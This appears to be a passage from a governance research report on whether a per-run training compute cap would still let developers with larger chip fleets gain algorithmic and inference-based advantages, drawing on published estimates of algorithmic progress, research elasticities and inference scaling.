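The smaller laboratory can do better by screening ideas on small models first. Testing 9,500 ideas at a thousandth of the permitted size would take 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of its yearly research compute, and leave enough for about 45 full-size runs to check the best candidates. If small-test results had a correlation of r with full-size quality, the top-scoring idea would be, on average, 3.8 × r standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.6, this is about as good as spending all 55 runs on full-size tests. At 0.9, it is 3.5 standard deviations,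 close to OpenAI's result. Most of the large owner's advantage in this model therefore disappears if small tests are reliable.

In practice, researchers also use each result to choose their next experiment. Suppose both developers divide their year into ten rounds, and each round builds on the best idea from the previous one. OpenAI can test 950 ideas per round and the smaller laboratory five or six. Over the year, OpenAI gains about 32 standard deviations and the smaller laboratory about 12, so the ratio of their gains rises from 1.7 to about 2.7. But in some research, a team cannot choose its next experiment until the last one has finished, and extra chips are then of little use.

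The bell curve may also be the wrong shape, because it makes exceptionally good ideas very rare. Gundlach and colleagues found that a handful of innovations account for most of the historical gains. If the distribution of idea quality had a much heavier tail, so that the expected best result grew with the square root of the number of runs, 174 times the runs would give about 13 times the gain. In a field where one discovery like the transformer outweighs hundreds of small improvements, a developer that can make many more attempts has a larger advantage than the table shows. The model also assumes someone can come up with 9,500 different ideas worth testing.

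### Gains that depended on growing runs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their ablations accounted for very little of that gain. Most single changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the benefits overlapped. Returning four parts of a modern transformer to older versions together made it only 1.33 times less efficient, compared with the 3.55 times predicted from the separate results.

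They then looked for innovations that help more as training runs grow. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared them with similarly sized LSTMs, an older design for language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a moderately low loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The fitted curves show how this advantage grows. The part of the loss above the floor fell in proportion to computation^−0.093 for transformers and computation^−0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal gives

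transformer's advantage ∝ (LSTM computation)^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ (LSTM computation)^0.28

so the advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computation grows tenfold. Modern transformers and ones built from older parts had almost the same exponent, −0.093 against −0.089, so the changes between them seem to help about equally at every size.

A second innovation also mattered more in larger runs. Researchers at OpenAI had recommended in 2020 that developers use additional computation mostly to make models larger. A group at DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers should increase training data at the same rate as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from the published formulas, then extrapolated all their estimates to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training computation of notable models in 2023.

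| Source of the gain | Improvement in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every size | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On that scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. Most of the measured progress therefore came from two innovations that became more valuable as developers trained larger models.

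The exact figures are sensitive to how the results are extrapolated. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP and that the paper extends their results by five orders of magnitude or more. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the progress in every case. The 88% may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues treated the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Later studies cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* found that its benefit also grows with scale.

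### What remains when run size is frozen

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers would keep the transformer's full advantage over older designs at that size, but the advantage would stop growing. A new discovery of the same kind would bring a one-time gain, equal to its value at 10^24 FLOP. Steady progress would come from changes that help at every size. The 2.6-fold gain in the table amounts to about 17% a year from 2017 to 2023. It leaves out better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains at roughly threefold and 1.7-fold, though they call both estimates highly uncertain. Including them would raise the rate to a little over 50% a year.

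Experiments at a fixed size produced similar results. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Together, they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 per year.

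This is about half the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's draft agreement cites, and the difference compounds quickly.

| | At 3× per year | At 1.57× per year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a one-year lead in methods | 3× | 1.57× |
| Value of a two-year lead | 9× | 2.5× |
| Time until a run of 10^24 FLOP matches an earlier run of 10^26 | 4.2 years | 10.2 years |

If the slower rate applied to capped runs, the cap would hold back new models for much longer, and a research lead would be worth much less. Forethought similarly concludes that if most past progress depended on making runs larger, a hard limit on run size works better than earlier estimates implied, and banning research on algorithms becomes less necessary.

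But the slower rate is still fast enough to support Premise 2, and large sweeps can find the kind of gains that come from better data. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could discover by training models on different data and comparing the results. They also caution that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, so better data may bring smaller gains at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^19.

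A freeze on the size of training runs would not rule out large breakthroughs. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that if all training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have improved 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain would have come from the transformer.

Full-size tests could be very valuable for finding the next breakthrough of this kind. A new design might improve on the transformer in the way that the transformer improved on the LSTM, but only match its efficiency at 10^21 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, it would be about seven times as efficient. A laboratory that tested it only at 10^21 might discard it, while a large owner testing at full size would almost certainly notice its advantage. A scaling ladder could reveal the same advantage with less compute, because the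 new design's curve would be steeper even in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues found the difference between transformers and LSTMs in final experiments that took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, though they already knew which design would win.

These estimates give little information about post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with a plausible range of twofold to 50-fold. It adds that capabilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs. Forethought suspects that training models to reason also works better at larger scales, but finds no conclusive evidence. If post-training methods can keep improving this quickly within MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP, a developer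 with more chips for experiments could gain a much larger lead than the pre-training figures suggest.

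## How far more chips speed up algorithmic progress

Premise 3 is that a developer with more chips gets more of the research advances. Extra chips very likely help, since a developer with a large fleet can run every experiment a smaller rival can, and many more. But the size of the benefit is uncertain and depends partly on whether the developer has enough researchers to design and interpret the extra experiments.

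### What past innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from the models' predecessors. Barnett, who works at MIRI, estimated the total FLOP behind each innovation by adding up the training computation of every model in the original paper, and also recorded the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

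| Innovation | Total FLOP | Chip speed, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| ZeRO, which splits the data needed for training across chips (2019) | Negligible | 50 |
| Rules for balancing model size and data (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 | Not known |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a transformer (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once (2024) | 3.85 × 10^23 | Not known |

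Nine of the 36 needed almost no training computation. Most are faster ways to do the same calculations, so their inventors needed many chips to test them but did not have to train whole models.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict limits. About half needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more computing capacity than 8 H100s provide. The second result is less certain because Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Ten of the other 13 used more than 10^22 FLOP, which would take 8 H100s at least six weeks at 35% utilisation, so the true share that could be developed on 8 H100s is probably lower. However, most of the innovations known to have needed more hardware are ways of training one model across many chips, which matter less when the size of each run is capped.

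Barnett's FLOP limit is much stricter than a per-run cap because it would cover everything a researcher or company computes in a given period, while a per-run cap applies to each model separately. Barnett therefore compares the limit with the sum of all the training in a paper. Even the largest total in the catalogue, for multi-token prediction, is below 10^24 FLOP, so a per-run cap at that level would have blocked none of the 36. The total is below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval, for 24 of them.

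All 36 innovations together took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory with 10,000 chips could repeat that published research in ten days using half its chips. OpenAI could do it in under an hour and a half. University groups produced seven of the innovations, including FlashAttention. A developer doesn't need an enormous number of chips to make the kind of discovery that leading companies adopt.

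But these totals cover only published experiments. They leave out failed ideas and early trials, which may have used far more compute. If the true total was a hundred times the published one, the smaller laboratory would need 2.7 years to run the whole catalogue, and OpenAI less than six days. Nobody outside the companies knows the true multiple, and it matters greatly to Premise 3, because the advantage of owning many chips grows with the number of failed experiments behind each success.

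Other omissions have a similar effect. Researchers often use more compute on later tests at larger scale than on the first paper, and closed companies such as OpenAI do not publish their internal innovations. Post-training is also missing, although Barnett thinks those experiments may have needed less compute. On the other hand, most of these researchers had plenty of chips for their work, and with fewer they would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned weak ideas sooner.

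The computation used to develop each innovation is also rising. Among innovations that required more than negligible computation, total FLOP grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.86 to 3.38, and the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Computation per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold, so falling prices explain only part of the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP in total and 1,000 H100s. After two and a half years, a laboratory whose chip fleet stayed the same size would have enough computation for only a tenth as many innovations. OpenAI's fleet has grown faster than the computation used per innovation, so it would have enough for more innovations each year. However, researchers tend to use the chips they have, so part of the trend may reflect a growing supply of chips rather than a growing need for them.

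### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

A developer with few chips might compensate by hiring more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how well one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is zero, the company needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

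The standard formula for combining the two inputs is

research effort = [s × compute^ρ + (1 − s) × researchers^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Compute and researchers are both measured relative to a starting point where the company has them in balance, and s is compute's share of research spending at that point. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts this share at 0.59 to 0.75, with a central value of 0.67. The table uses the central value and keeps the number of researchers constant.

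| σ | Research effort with ten times the chips | Research effort with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0× | 0.10× |
| 0.61 | 3.1× | 0.16× |
| 1 | 4.7× | 0.21× |
| 2.58 | 6.3× | 0.32× |

When researchers cannot easily replace chips (a low elasticity of substitution), a large developer gains less from extra chips, but a small one loses more from having too few. Low elasticity therefore favors laboratories with enough chips to keep their researchers busy over those without.

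Estimates of σ for AI research are scarce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI saying it knew of no good estimate. The table's value of 0.61 comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It measures a slightly different quantity, how well AI systems doing research tasks can replace human researchers. The value is borrowed from a model of the wider economy, and Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible.

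Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' choices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and the amount of training compute. They measured how much compute per employee increased as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

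Their second model changes one of the inputs. As final training runs grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models:

frontier-scale experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here the constant x is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be while still letting researchers extrapolate reliably. If a thousandth of full size is enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and frontier-scale experiments appear to be near-perfect complements.

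The two models produce opposite results because, relative to wages, a FLOP became much cheaper while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Companies bought so much more compute that wages took a smaller share of their spending, as happens when one input can replace another. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose even as compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them.

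Neither estimate is reliable. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to infer many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the baseline estimate fell to 1.49, with an error margin that includes 1. Pricing compute differently reduced the baseline estimate to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers mild complements.

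The weakest data are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant fraction would not change their results, but if the fraction changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption is especially damaging to the second model because it makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. Research compute then cancels out, and the result depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

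The choice of model matters a great deal under a per-run cap. In the baseline model, research effort depends on total research compute, which the cap doesn't limit, so a large fleet keeps its advantage. In the second model, the cap fixes the size of a frontier-scale experiment. Without a cap, a developer that put all its research chips into a three-month final run could do only about four runs of that size in a year. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI could do 9,500 cap-sized runs in a year and the smaller laboratory could do 55.

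If researchers and frontier-scale experiments are near-perfect complements, OpenAI would soon have more experiments than its researchers could use. Extra chips would then add little, and the gap between the two developers would depend mostly on the size of their research teams. This conclusion holds only if 55 full-size experiments, plus smaller tests, are enough for the smaller laboratory's staff, and if OpenAI cannot use its spare chips in place of additional researchers.

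### Experiment compute and inference compute

AI agents that write code and run experiments could supply some of that missing labour, and they run on inference compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore treat experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs to research. A shortage of either could hold back progress. Better AI researchers are of limited use without chips to test their ideas on, and a developer with plenty of chips for experiments may have too few to run many AI researchers at once.

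Cunningham and colleagues do not find enough evidence to say which shortage matters more. They call Whitfill and Wu's estimates inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether larger training runs require more experiment compute. They also find no public figures on how much compute companies use for inference in their research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not disclose the share itself.

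One test suggests that the returns to more inference currently fall quickly. Researchers asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and measured the agents' progress as spending on inference and experiments increased. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept making progress at around $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. If agents are this limited in general, a large chip owner gains little by running the same agents for longer. But the agents' results, published in July 2026, come from a single run on one narrow task, and stronger agents may keep improving for longer.

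Better evidence would have to come from the companies. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would bear directly on Premise 3.

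### An equation for research progress

Economists often describe research with an equation in which new ideas depend on the effort spent looking for them and on how many ideas people have already found. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI and use experiment compute as the only measure of effort:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of a developer's algorithms, measured as a multiplier on training compute. If A doubles, a training run gives the same result as one twice as large did before. dA/dt is how fast A improves, and E is experiment compute. The exponents λ and β are positive.

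The exponent λ describes how well research works in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the experiment compute doubles the speed of improvement. At λ = 0.5, doubling it raises the speed by only 41%, because some of the extra experiments duplicate one another. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed amount of experiment compute would improve the algorithms by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it would add the same absolute amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage as A grows.

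When experiment compute grows at a constant rate, the growth of A also settles at a constant rate:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues say that the gap to this steady rate currently halves within months, because compute is growing so fast.

Whitfill and colleagues used the equation to forecast how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In their model, halving the growth of a developer's research compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. In November 2025, using OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, they forecast that agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. Data from two families of open models were consistent with one part of the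 theory, but the researchers did not consider this evidence decisive.

### How far the smaller developer falls behind

The same equation can be used to compare two developers. Suppose that they share nothing, one has ten times the experiment compute of the other, and both fleets grow fourfold a year. At any moment, the smaller developer has the compute that the larger one had some time earlier. The length of that lag follows from

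4^lag = 10, so lag = ln 10 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years

If both fleets have been growing this way for long enough, the smaller developer's algorithms are also as good as the larger one's were 1.7 years earlier. This lag depends only on the ratio of the fleets' sizes and how fast they grow, not on the exponents λ and β.

| Ratio of the fleets | Lag if fleets triple each year | Lag if fleets quadruple each year |
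|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 174 | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |

Fourfold growth is close to recent growth rates. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, so capacity probably grows somewhat faster than spending.

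The exponents determine how much better the larger developer's algorithms are. Once both developers grow steadily, A is proportional to E^(λ/β), so ten times the compute makes the algorithms 10^(λ/β) times as efficient. Ho and Whitfill obtained a ratio λ/β of about 0.95 from the growth of OpenAI's compute and staff and an estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, which would give the larger developer a ninefold advantage. Estimates of the ratio vary widely. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models, which would make the advantage sevenfold and 78-fold, respectively. These two estimates measure the returns to research effort in general, not to compute alone.

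The calculation rests on several strong assumptions:

- The developers learn nothing from each other.
- Their researchers are equally good, and both developers use the same share of their chips for experiments.
- Experiment compute is the only input to research.
- Progress does not start to feed on itself as AI systems take over the research.

The first assumption is false in practice, and the spread of ideas between laboratories could shorten the lag considerably.

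Adding researchers to the model changes the lag only modestly. Suppose research effort is proportional to compute^0.67 × researchers^0.33 (the σ = 1 case), and staff at both developers grow 2.3-fold a year, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI. If both developers have the same number of researchers, the lag falls from 1.7 to about 1.3 years. If the developer with a tenth of the chips also has a tenth of the researchers, the lag rises to 1.9 years. Whitfill and colleagues also add researchers in an appendix, but they use 0.67 as the exponent for researchers, whereas Ho and Whitfill give that figure for compute.

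Ho and Whitfill warn that this kind of equation sets no limit on how much research a developer can do at once. Under such an equation, enough effort would make progress almost instantaneous, even though experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. Comparisons are therefore less trustworthy when developers' fleets differ 174-fold than when they differ by a factor of two or ten.

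The assumption about progress feeding on itself still seems reasonable, but it may not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would begin if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point since early 2025 has been about 9%, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think overstates the benefit. They also say the gain per point has been rising. In a self-sustaining acceleration, a small initial lead could grow very large before the smaller developer reached the same stage.

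### If fleets stop growing

The lag stays at 1.7 years only because the smaller developer's fleet keeps growing and reaches the larger fleet's present size 1.7 years from now. If a shortage of power, a lack of money or a legal limit stopped both fleets from growing, the smaller fleet would never reach that size. The smaller developer would then have to match the larger developer's algorithms by experimenting for longer with fewer chips.

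The equation still has a simple solution in this case. Tadepalli writes it in a form where A^β rises in step with the research a developer has done so far, after allowing for duplicated work. With constant fleets, A^β therefore rises by a constant amount each year, and the larger developer's yearly amount is 10^λ times the smaller one's. If fleets had been growing fourfold a year until the freeze, the wait for the smaller developer is

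wait = (10^λ − 1) × (t + 1 ÷ (λ × ln 4))

where t is the number of years after the freeze at which the larger developer reached the level in question.

| When the larger developer reached the level | Wait if λ = 1 | Wait if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the freeze | 6.5 years | 3.1 years |
| One year after | 15.5 years | 5.3 years |
| Three years after | 33.5 years | 9.6 years |

The lag thus widens with time, and it widens faster if research works well in parallel. The gap in algorithm quality stays the same, because both developers slow down in the same proportion. If λ/β is 0.95, the larger developer's algorithms remain nine times as efficient throughout. At λ = 1, both developers' algorithms would improve 2.3-fold in the first year after the freeze, compared with 3.7-fold a year before it, and only about 1.3-fold in the third year. This slowdown is the main reason catching up takes so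 long.

Under a per-run cap, the gap in efficiency is the more useful measure, because every developer's runs have the same maximum size.

### What the lead is worth when run size is fixed

The ideas equation is also a weak guide to the effects of a per-run cap because it attributes all algorithmic progress to research. Gundlach and colleagues found that most measured pre-training progress came from innovations that became more valuable as training runs grew. Epoch AI points out that existing models of research leave this out, so they could greatly overstate the importance of research effort. A cap would remove this source of progress for every developer.

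The cap would not change the lag in years, as long as the equation holds and fleets keep growing, but it could make each year of lead worth much less. The table shows the larger developer's efficiency advantage if fleets grow fourfold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Ten times the chips | 174 times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (pre-training at a fixed run size) | 2.1× | 5.4× |
| 3× | 6.2× | 60× |
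| 10× (with post-training) | 46× | 5,300× |

Patel and Han measured the lowest rate, in small models of constant size. The highest is Epoch AI's uncertain best guess, from a period when training runs were not capped. Real developers differ by less than the most extreme entries in the table. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. That comparison excludes reasoning models. The developers could also learn from each other, and they differed in much more than their chips.

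The advantage might even disappear in time. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the size of the training run:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds training compute, T, further research has no effect until training runs become larger. If a cap fixed T, the developer with more chips would reach this limit first and then stop improving, and the smaller developer would eventually catch up.

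Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that progress would stop in this way. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If they knew runs would stay small, they would look for methods that work better in small runs, as many academic laboratories already do.

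## What uncapped inference adds

A per-run cap frees chips from large training runs. A developer can use those chips for inference, which the cap does not count, as well as for experiments.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a developer can readily find other uses for its chips. After early signs that its new Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI moved work on the model to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures cover only one week, and the chips went to other training work rather than inference. But a developer under a per-run cap would have the same incentive to keep its chips busy.

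How much uncapped inference helps the developer depends on what it is used for. The developer can use it to get longer answers from a capped model, produce training data for the next model, or run AI agents that do research.

### Longer answers from a capped model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can often solve harder problems if the developer lets it write more steps. Each extra token takes more computing, all of it for inference rather than training.

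Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argued that extra inference could undermine rules based on training computation. If longer answers can substitute for a larger training run, a developer can stay under the threshold and make up the difference with inference. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. Ord cites estimates that ten times the inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training. At those rates, matching 1,000 times the training would take between 1,000 and two million times as much inference.

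Ord did not conclude that governments should abandon training thresholds. Models with more training also improve when they reason for longer, so the most capable systems will probably still use a lot of both training and inference. Current methods tend to reach a point where more inference brings no further improvement.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument against public benchmark results during a fellowship at MIRI. Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference compute to compensate.

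This estimate comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. To score 70%, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The ratio is about 14, or 10^1.16, so the stated rate of 10^1.4 looks too high for this example. Both rates fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI in 2023, when they found that cutting training compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

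Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computing, because a small model needs less computing to produce each one. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token. The table assumes that both models were trained on the standard 20 tokens per parameter and that the counts cover one pass through the test.

| | Trained with 10^24 FLOP | Trained with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
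| Parameters | 90 billion | 290 billion |
| Tokens per question | 8,100 | 560 |
| FLOP per question | 1.5 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^14 |

On these assumptions, the smaller model writes 14 times as many tokens but uses only about 4.5 times as much compute. A laboratory with 10,000 chips could use half of them to answer about 100 million questions a day this way. That figure uses the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, which is generous for inference. A developer therefore does not need a huge fleet to make up for a single tenfold gap in training compute.

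If the rate of 25 held over a gap of 1,000, the developer would need 25^3, or about 16,000, times as much inference, which is close to Ord's figure. That would still be a small amount of computing for a single question. A response of 560 tokens would grow to about 9 million, which would use roughly 80 minutes of computing on one H100.

But the model would probably reach its plateau well before then. In most of the half-year periods that Ruiloba Portilla examined, the run with the most tokens did not get the highest score. Epoch AI also finds that developers can trade training for inference only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Presumably some questions require knowledge or skills that the model did not acquire in training and cannot gain by thinking for longer.

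Two open models from OpenAI fall on either side of MIRI's proposed cap. Training gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much. The larger model scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests, although each comparison used only two levels of effort per model. On the difficult tasks that most worry supporters of a cap, inference therefore seems to be a poor substitute for training.

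The plateau can move as models improve. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they can use more tokens before they stop improving. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. A per-run cap would not stop developers from finding better ways to use inference. The data are too sparse to show whether the exchange rate is changing, and most of the tests cover science, mathematics and programming.

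Ruiloba Portilla also did not study repeated sampling, in which a model attempts the same problem many times and the developer keeps a successful answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts give it a 99% chance of solving it. At 8,100 tokens per attempt, this would take about six hours on one H100. If the model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, a billion attempts give it a 63% chance. This would take the smaller laboratory ten days on half its chips, and OpenAI less than an hour and a half. A very large fleet is therefore useful for problems that a model very rarely solves, provided a computer can check the answers, as it can with many programs and mathematical proofs.

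For most individual problems, though, extra chips soon stop helping. They mainly let a developer produce more answers at once. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. A developer with more chips can therefore serve more customers at high reasoning effort, but this does not by itself make its next model better.

### Training data made by inference

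Developers can improve the next model by using inference to produce its training data. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to make many attempts at a problem. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the first model's parameters to make successful ones more likely. A developer can also save the best written-out solutions and train another model on them. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on data from many runs of an earlier model, o1.

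Ord's larger concern is that developers could turn this into a loop, known as iterated distillation and amplification:

1. The developer gives a model much more inference than usual, so that it performs better.
2. The developer trains a new model to match that performance without the extra inference.
3. The developer repeats the process with the new model.

The loop worked very well for the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with an untrained network for predicting good moves from a position and estimating each player's chance of winning. To strengthen its play, DeepMind used the network to guide a search through possible continuations, consulting it thousands of times. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other this way. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games, and used the improved network in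 the next round.

Within three days, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It plateaued after 40 days and 29 million games, or roughly 1,160 rounds. By then its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network scored 3,055, which is professional level.

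It is much less clear that the loop would work for language models. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any laboratory use it successfully for one, and warned that progress might stop after a few rounds or require larger models each time, which a per-run cap would make harder to train. In the experiments with specialist models described earlier, a student that only imitated its teachers stopped improving at their average level, which suggests that imitation is not enough. Extra inference would have to produce better answers in every round, which is easier in Go because the rules always determine who won.

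Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are now in place. Relative to the size that would make the best use of their training computation, models have been shrinking by about 42% a year, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of running a standard collection of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold in a calculation that leaves out an outlier. Developers can therefore generate training data much more cheaply. But the same trends would appear if developers only wanted to serve customers at lower cost, so this is weak evidence that any company is running the loop.

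Whether a cap counts the inference depends partly on when it takes place. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. The natural reading is that attempts generated during such a run count towards its total, and that AlphaGo Zero's whole loop would be a single run. But a developer could generate the same text in advance, which would change no parameters and so would probably not count, and train on it later.

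Inspectors reviewing a run above 10^22 FLOP could still object to how its training data were made, but the draft does not specify how much inference a developer may use to make them. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this gap by counting the inference used to make private training data.

The difference can be large. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers to each problem and trains a model of the same size on the best one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as inference, so

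computing per token kept ÷ parameters = (100 × 2) + 6 = 206

For each token it keeps, the developer uses 206 operations per parameter, 200 for inference and six for training. Under a rule that counts only training, it could train on 34 times as much selected data within MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP as under a rule that counts both. The uncounted inference would come to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the cap on a full training run.

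The smaller laboratory could generate about 16 such datasets a year if it used all its research compute, and OpenAI could generate about 2,900. But the cap still limits how much data a developer can use in each run, so a large owner would benefit mainly by being more selective about that data. With 174 times the inference, it could keep the best of 17,400 answers instead of the best of 100. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the average quality of the chosen answer would rise from 2.5 to 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, a 1.6-fold gain.

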